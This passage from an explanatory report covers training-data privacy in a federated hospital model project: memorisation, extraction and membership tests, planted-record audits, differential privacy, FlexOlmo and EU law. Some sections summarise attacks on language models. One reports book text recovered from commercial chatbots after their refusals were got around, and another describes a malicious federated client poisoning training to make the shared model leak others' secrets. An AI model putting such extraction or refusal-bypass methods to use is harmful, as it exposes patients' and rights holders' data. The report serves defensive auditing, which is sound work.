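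A competitor may also learn how to build a similar model without copying the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels for algorithmic know-how, separate from RAND's levels for weights. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. The lower levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The third adds formal classification of secrets and separate networks, and the highest may require isolated buildings and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication.

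Limiting outgoing data gives little protection here, because an important idea can be very short. Compartmentalisation also conflicts with open review, since the hospitals want to read all the code that will handle their patients' records. The developer can still keep its architecture in an encrypted file, but it should assume that three hospitals and their contractors will learn anything it puts in the training script. It should therefore keep its most valuable methods out of the script.

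## Testing what the trained model reveals about its data

The hospitals' finished model can reveal patient data even if nobody reconstructs a record from an update, the hardware protections work, and attestation confirms that the approved program ran on the approved records. Federated learning and confidential computing protect the training process, but people then use the resulting model, whose weights depend on the records. Training can store a patient's phone number in the weights just as easily inside a TEE as outside one.

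The hospitals' diagnostic network returns only a probability for each diagnosis, so it can't reproduce a record. But suppose the hospitals also fine-tune a language model on their clinical notes to draft discharge summaries. Some of the text it generates could be copied verbatim from a patient's notes.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership

A model has memorised a training record if it gives that record an unusually high probability because the record was in its training data. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a memorised record. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) stress in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a model can memorise a record without ever reproducing it. Membership inference reveals only whether a known record was in the training data, but that can be sensitive. If everyone in the training data had HIV, for example, confirming that a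 person's record was included discloses their diagnosis.

What an attacker can do depends on the access they have:

| Access | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Text output | Extraction by prompting |
| Probabilities | Stronger membership tests, and finding memorised text that is unlikely to appear in the output |
| Weights | All of this, with no output filter and no limit on queries |

In federated training, every hospital has the weights, and anyone with the weights can calculate how likely the model is to generate a given passage. This can reveal memorisation even when extracting the passage is impractical. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, Cooper and colleagues count a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ as a sign of memorisation. At that probability, an attacker sampling from the model would have to wait far too long for the passage to appear.

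*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual extraction test, which gives the model 50 tokens of a training text and checks whether it produces the next 50. With shorter texts, a correct completion may not be evidence of memorization, because the model may be able to predict the words without having seen the text. For example, almost any language model will complete "The patient went home in stable" with "condition". Cooper and colleagues measured this effect on OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. It correctly completed the last 10 tokens of about 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data, but also of about 1.8% of comparable unseen passages. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore ordinary predictions, so a test needs a matching set of unseen records for comparison.

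### An audit with planted records

A project can create this comparison on purpose by planting artificial records, often called canaries, before training. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, describe a complete audit of this kind at Google. The hospitals could adapt it as follows:

1. Write 2,000 artificial clinical notes in the same format as the real ones, each with some unusual details.
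2. Choose 1,000 at random and add them to the training data. Keep the other 1,000 out.
3. Train the model with the settings planned for the real one.
4. Compute the probability of each note under the trained model and under the starting model, which saw neither set.
5. Give the trained model the beginning of each note and check whether it produces the rest.

A note's score is its log-probability after training minus its log-probability before training. If training raises the log-probability from −150 to −120, the score is 30. Held-out notes also become more probable, because the model has learned how clinical notes are written, but a typical one starting at −150 might rise only to −138 and score 12. Without subtracting the starting value, a note that was already easy to predict could look memorised.

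The team then chooses a threshold that few held-out notes exceed. Suppose these are the results:

| | 1,000 planted notes | 1,000 held-out notes |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | 180 | 10 |
| Model completes the last 10 tokens correctly | 31 | 4 |

The false-positive rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%, and the true-positive rate is 18%. If an attacker starts with equal numbers of members and non-members and labels only patients above the threshold as members, 95% of those labels would be correct. For extraction, Mitchell and colleagues subtract the number of unseen notes the model completed, which leaves 27 notes that it probably reproduced from memory.

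The low false-positive rate matters because an average can hide the worst cases, as it can with reconstruction attacks. If the test identified about 170 planted notes with near certainty but did no better than chance on the others, its AUROC (how reliably it ranks planted notes above held-out ones) would be only 0.59, close to the 0.5 of random guessing.

The number of held-out notes also limits what the audit can show. Cooper and colleagues prove that an audit with N held-out records can't support a false-positive rate below 1/(N + 1). With 1,000 notes, that limit is about 0.1%. If Hospital A ran a private audit with only 100 held-out notes, the limit would be about 1%.

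**Which records to plant.** Mitchell and colleagues generated emails with a language model set to a high temperature, so its word choices were more random. The emails were odd enough to stand out but close enough to ordinary text for another model to learn them. They planted 3,000 among the published emails of the energy company Enron, held out 3,000 more, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the combined Enron and planted emails. With ten copies of each planted email, the test perfectly separated the most unusual ones from the held-out ones. Strings of random tokens worked less well unless the model was trained on them about 30 times.

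Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting records in the run that produces the final model, so that the audit covers the model people will use. But adding 1,000 invented patients to 10,000 real ones could teach a medical model false patterns. The hospitals would do better to train a second model with the same settings just for the audit. They should also plant some notes several times, because real patients often have more than one note.

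### Do membership tests measure membership?

Researchers have published many membership tests for large models but disagree about whether some of them detect membership at all. Most developers didn't plant test records before training, so researchers had to find members and non-members afterwards. Suppose the members are notes from 2022 and the non-members are notes from 2025. A test could separate them by looking for the name of a drug that came out in 2024, without using the model.

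This happens in practice. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites "blind" methods that far outperform published tests on the same data without access to the model. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a small image classifier trained on 300 images beat most membership tests on two benchmarks without using the tested model's output. The membership tests also wrongly indicated a difference in membership between sets of images from different sources when the images were all members or all non-members.

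Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using models whose developers saved checkpoints during training. If the data came in random order, texts used just before a checkpoint and just after it differ only in whether the checkpoint was trained on them. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) instead matches members and non-members by quality, date and vocabulary, and adds a deliberately mismatched version to measure the effect of the mismatch. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) tries to correct for the difference statistically.

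*Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) goes further and argues that accuracy and AUROC systematically fail to measure the real risk of memorisation. This criticism applies most strongly to claims about somebody else's finished model and much less to the hospitals' audit. The hospitals choose at random which notes to plant, so a large difference in scores between the planted notes and those left out must come from training. A patient who asks years later whether a model contains her record can learn little from a high score without comparable records that were certainly left out.

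Even a sound membership test doesn't show which records an attacker could extract. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) checked whether membership scores predicted which planted email addresses and phone numbers a model would reproduce. One recent membership test had an AUROC of only 0.54 at this task, and the best of the scores tested reached 0.69. The hospitals should therefore measure extraction directly.

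### Copies, model size and adapters

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises earlier research that found models memorise more when they are larger, when they see a text more often, and when the attacker supplies more of the text. Noor and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by fine-tuning four small language models with adapters for three passes over 75,000 examples, plus 800 planted records that each appeared between 1 and 50 times. The attacker knew the text before the email address or phone number and prompted the model for the rest. The table shows the percentage of planted records each model revealed.

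| Model | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies | 50 copies, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 16 | 64 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 47 | 88 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 62 | 83 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 46 | 45 |

Each column uses different records, so Noor and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 records with different numbers of copies. Extraction rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten, which confirms that the copies cause the leak.

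The table's low extraction rates for Gemma 3 and VaultGemma at up to ten copies come from runs in which all the models had similar training settings. With the settings that Noor and colleagues chose for each model's accuracy, extraction at ten copies rose from 1% to 94% for Gemma 3 and from 0% to 96% for VaultGemma. About 30% of the records that appeared only once could also be extracted from Gemma 3, though this varied widely between runs. A hospital that changes its learning rate after a clean audit should therefore repeat the audit. VaultGemma's differential privacy protects only its original training data, not records added later.

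Clipping gradients without adding noise reduced extraction at some repetition counts. With ten copies in the training data, it cut the extraction rate for Llama from 64% to 2%. With 50 copies, it made no difference for three of the models and increased extraction from Gemma 3.

Adapters reduce memorisation because they give training fewer weights in which to store a record. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, planted real medical notes with 296 patients' histories in three sets of medical questions. They copied 30% of the notes ten times. For Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on the pooled data, the share of passages that the model reproduced exactly depended strongly on the adapter's rank:

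| Adapter rank | Notes without copies | Notes with ten copies | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21% | 51.1% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 50% | 53.0% |

Raising the rank from 16 to 64 multiplied the leak from copied notes by almost 70 without improving accuracy. Rank 256 did improve accuracy by three percentage points, so a project may have to choose between higher accuracy and less leakage. Memorisation also rose with model size. On legal texts, Bossy and colleagues scored memorisation from 0 to 1. When they trained all the weights, the 3-billion-weight model scored 0.29 and a 70-billion-weight model scored 0.55. With adapters, the scores fell to 0.06 and 0.17.

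### Federated and pooled training compared

Bossy and colleagues also trained the same models with federated learning, using three clients and five rounds of averaging. The federated models generally memorised less than those trained on pooled data, perhaps because averaging dilutes what each client's model has learned about a single record. But memorisation was still "alarmingly high" when they trained all the weights, and Llama 2 7B memorised slightly more than it did in pooled training. Training adapters instead of all the weights reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten, with almost no loss of accuracy.

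*Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from federated training. The study also used three clients, but it measured memorization of ordinary training text instead of planted records, and it used a plagiarism detector that counted paraphrases and similar ideas as well as exact copies. The table gives the percentage of prompts that led Qwen2.5-3B to produce something from the training data.

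| Task | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.56% | 0.43% |
| Dialogue | 3.42% | 3.99% |
| Answering questions | 2.15% | 2.92% |

They also tested whether prompting the model with the beginning of one client's text could make it output another client's text. In the dialogue task, it did so for 1.45% of prompts, compared with 1.53% for the client's own text. A hospital could therefore learn something about another hospital's patients by prompting the shared model with its own notes. Some of these matches may be stock phrases that appear in all three datasets, which would explain why the two rates are so close. Bossy and colleagues' planted notes are better evidence about leaks of identifiable records, but Udsa and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that federated training prevents subtler leaks.

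Both experiments assume honest clients. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), one malicious client among ten trained on data designed to expose 100 of the other clients' secrets, none of which it had seen. The shared model then revealed 83 to 100% of them, while its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Secure aggregation would hide such a client's updates from the server, so the hospitals should run an extraction test on the finished model even if its accuracy looks normal.

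### FlexOlmo: sharing modules instead of updates

FlexOlmo, which the American research institute Ai2 released in July 2025, lets data owners contribute to one language model without exchanging updates every round. The method starts with a public model (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025, *FlexOlmo*). Each owner copies part of it and trains the copy on its own data, alongside the original part, which stays frozen. Because every copy learns to work with the same frozen part, the copies can later work together. The owners hand in their trained copies, and the combined model routes each token to several of them.

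The largest version has 37 billion weights, in one public module and seven from simulated data owners. Across 31 tasks, it scored 41% higher than the public model in relative terms. In a smaller test, a version with four modules averaged 47.8. Models trained on all the data averaged 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much.

The modules may have memorised some of their training data, so Shi and colleagues tested whether text could be extracted from the model, using 10,000 mathematical documents. They had the model generate ten continuations from the first 32 tokens of each document, and counted the document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

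| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not seen them | 0.1% |
| Model trained on the mathematical data | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics module | 0.7% |
| Deliberately overtrained model, to check the test | 60% |

The last row helps show that the low numbers didn't come from a broken test. Subtracting the public model's 0.1% leaves about 60 documents that the combined model revealed. Shi and colleagues expect other data to leak less, because the mathematical set was the smallest and they trained on it three times. But the 0.7% covers only the combined model, and whoever assembles that model receives the separate modules and can query the mathematics module without the other six. For private data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the module with differential privacy.

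### How an audit relates to the privacy budget

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, while an audit shows what particular attacks did achieve. The two can be compared directly. If a test has a false-positive rate of 1% and δ is negligible, the privacy budget allows at most these true-positive rates:

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
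| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

For small values of ε, the true-positive rate can't exceed e^ε times the false-positive rate, so the 18% in the worked example means ε must be at least ln(0.18 / 0.01) ≈ 2.9. Both rates come from only 1,000 notes, and allowing for chance lowers this bound to about 2.1. That adjustment treats the notes as independent, which is only approximately true when they all go into one model. If the training program reported ε = 1, the team should look for a mistake, perhaps in the noise or in how the program chooses its batches.

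A clean audit doesn't prove that ε is small. Mitchell and colleagues trained one model with so little noise that its formal guarantee was worthless. The measured leakage stayed below the level they consider worrying with every older type of planted record they tried, and exceeded it only with their own high-temperature records, so an auditor using the older records would have passed the model. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) notes that audits based on one training run take much less compute than audits based on many, but also detect less.

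Audits can also find far less leakage than the formal guarantee allows. Noor and colleagues trained their four models with ε = 5, which formally permits an almost perfect membership test, but the test did no better than chance. They extracted none of the planted records in 9,600 attempts, even though the guarantee is far weaker for someone whose phone number appears 50 times. Results for ε = 3 and ε = 8 were almost the same. A stronger attack might still succeed, so the hospitals should use the privacy budget to decide how much risk they can accept and the audit to check that the software works. Mitchell and colleagues likewise call a good audit result necessary but often insufficient.

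### Reducing what a model reveals

**Removing duplicates** takes little effort and should come first. If a hospital's software copies the same note into ten files, keeping one copy could remove most of the risk. But ordinary deduplication looks for repeated passages, so it can miss a patient's phone number that appears in 20 different notes. The hospitals should also search for repeated names, numbers and addresses. Tools that strip out identifying details help but miss some. Bossy and colleagues cite a test of three such tools on the same collection of medical notes they used, and none of the tools removed every identifying detail.

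Differential privacy had the strongest effect in these experiments, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. On a test of logical inference between sentences, ε = 5 reduced Gemma 2's accuracy from 86.5% to 73.8% and Llama's from 78.8% to 47.4%. When Noor and colleagues tuned the settings for accuracy, Gemma 2 lost only 8 points, so tuning may recover some of the accuracy lost in a first attempt.

Output filters block answers that contain protected text, and developers also train models to refuse requests for it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested such safeguards on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They measured what percentage of the first *Harry Potter* book they could recover from each model almost word for word in one run.

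| Model | Recovered | Had to get around a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

A famous book is an extreme case, because the training data probably contains many copies of it and quotations from it. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. The settings also differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. But it does show that a safeguard on the output leaves the text in the weights, where someone who gets around the safeguard can still reach it. An output filter also gives no protection against someone who has stolen the weights, since they can run the model without it.

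**Restricted release** limits who can use the model and what it returns. The diagnostic network could return only the most likely diagnosis instead of all the probabilities, which would make membership tests harder. The hospitals could also keep the language model to themselves and release only artificial notes it has written. Mitchell and colleagues tested this by generating 100,000 artificial emails with their fine-tuned model and training another model on them. The second model revealed much less about the planted emails than the first, but the researchers could still detect many of them and reconstruct parts of some, so artificial notes need their own audit.

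**Unlearning** tries to change a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records. The reliable method is to train again without them, which is practical for the hospitals' small diagnostic network but expensive for a large language model. Faster methods adjust the existing weights, but it is hard to tell whether they have removed a record or only made the model less likely to output it. To check a method, the team uses it to remove half of the planted notes and tests whether those notes' scores fall to the level of the held-out notes.

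FlexOlmo makes it simple to remove all of one contributor's data. If Hospital B leaves the project, the others delete its module, and nothing else needs to change because no other module was trained on B's data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. If only one of B's patients withdraws consent, however, B has to retrain its whole module. No form of unlearning changes copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

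For discharge summaries, the hospitals should probably remove duplicates and identifying details, then train a low-rank adapter, using differential privacy if the summaries remain accurate enough. They should restrict access in any case.

### When is a model anonymous?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous information. If the hospitals' model is anonymous, they can share it much more freely. If it isn't, the weights may count as personal data, and anyone who stores them or passes them on would then need a legal basis.

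In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators should judge each case (EDPB, 2024). A model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

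The organisation responsible for the data bears the burden of proof and, according to Velli's legal commentary, must provide evidence that the likelihood is insignificant. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* advises companies to set up an assessment procedure and document the results. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* mentions membership inference and inversion attacks among the methods to consider, and a planted-record audit tests for vulnerability to such attacks.

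The opinion gives no percentage that counts as insignificant. A true-positive rate of 18% at 1% false positives would be hard to defend, and so would 27 reproduced notes. A result no better than chance would help the hospitals, but a regulator could still ask whether they tried strong enough attacks. Access should also matter, because publishing the weights gives everyone the strongest means of attack. A model might pass the test while only a few doctors can query it, then fail once its weights are public.

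A later German copyright ruling, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, took a similar view. In the case, brought by a music rights society, the court found that both the works memorised in a model's weights and the text the model produces can be infringing copies. Ahmed and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal. The ruling doesn't decide whether weights contain personal data, but it treats them as able to hold a copy even when nobody is prompting the model.

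The EDPB has since addressed how developers collect data in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which it adopted for public consultation in July 2026. The guidelines recommend filtering out certain kinds of data and using artificial, anonymised or pseudonymised data where feasible. They cover private organisations that take data from websites, so they don't apply directly to hospital records.

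The law may also change. According to *AI* (2026), a critical article by the privacy campaign group noyb, EU member states have approved a change to the GDPR that creates "massive loopholes for AI". The hospitals should have a lawyer check the current text before they release a model. They should also keep the audit results, the exact training settings and the planted notes, so they can repeat the tests when someone publishes a better attack.
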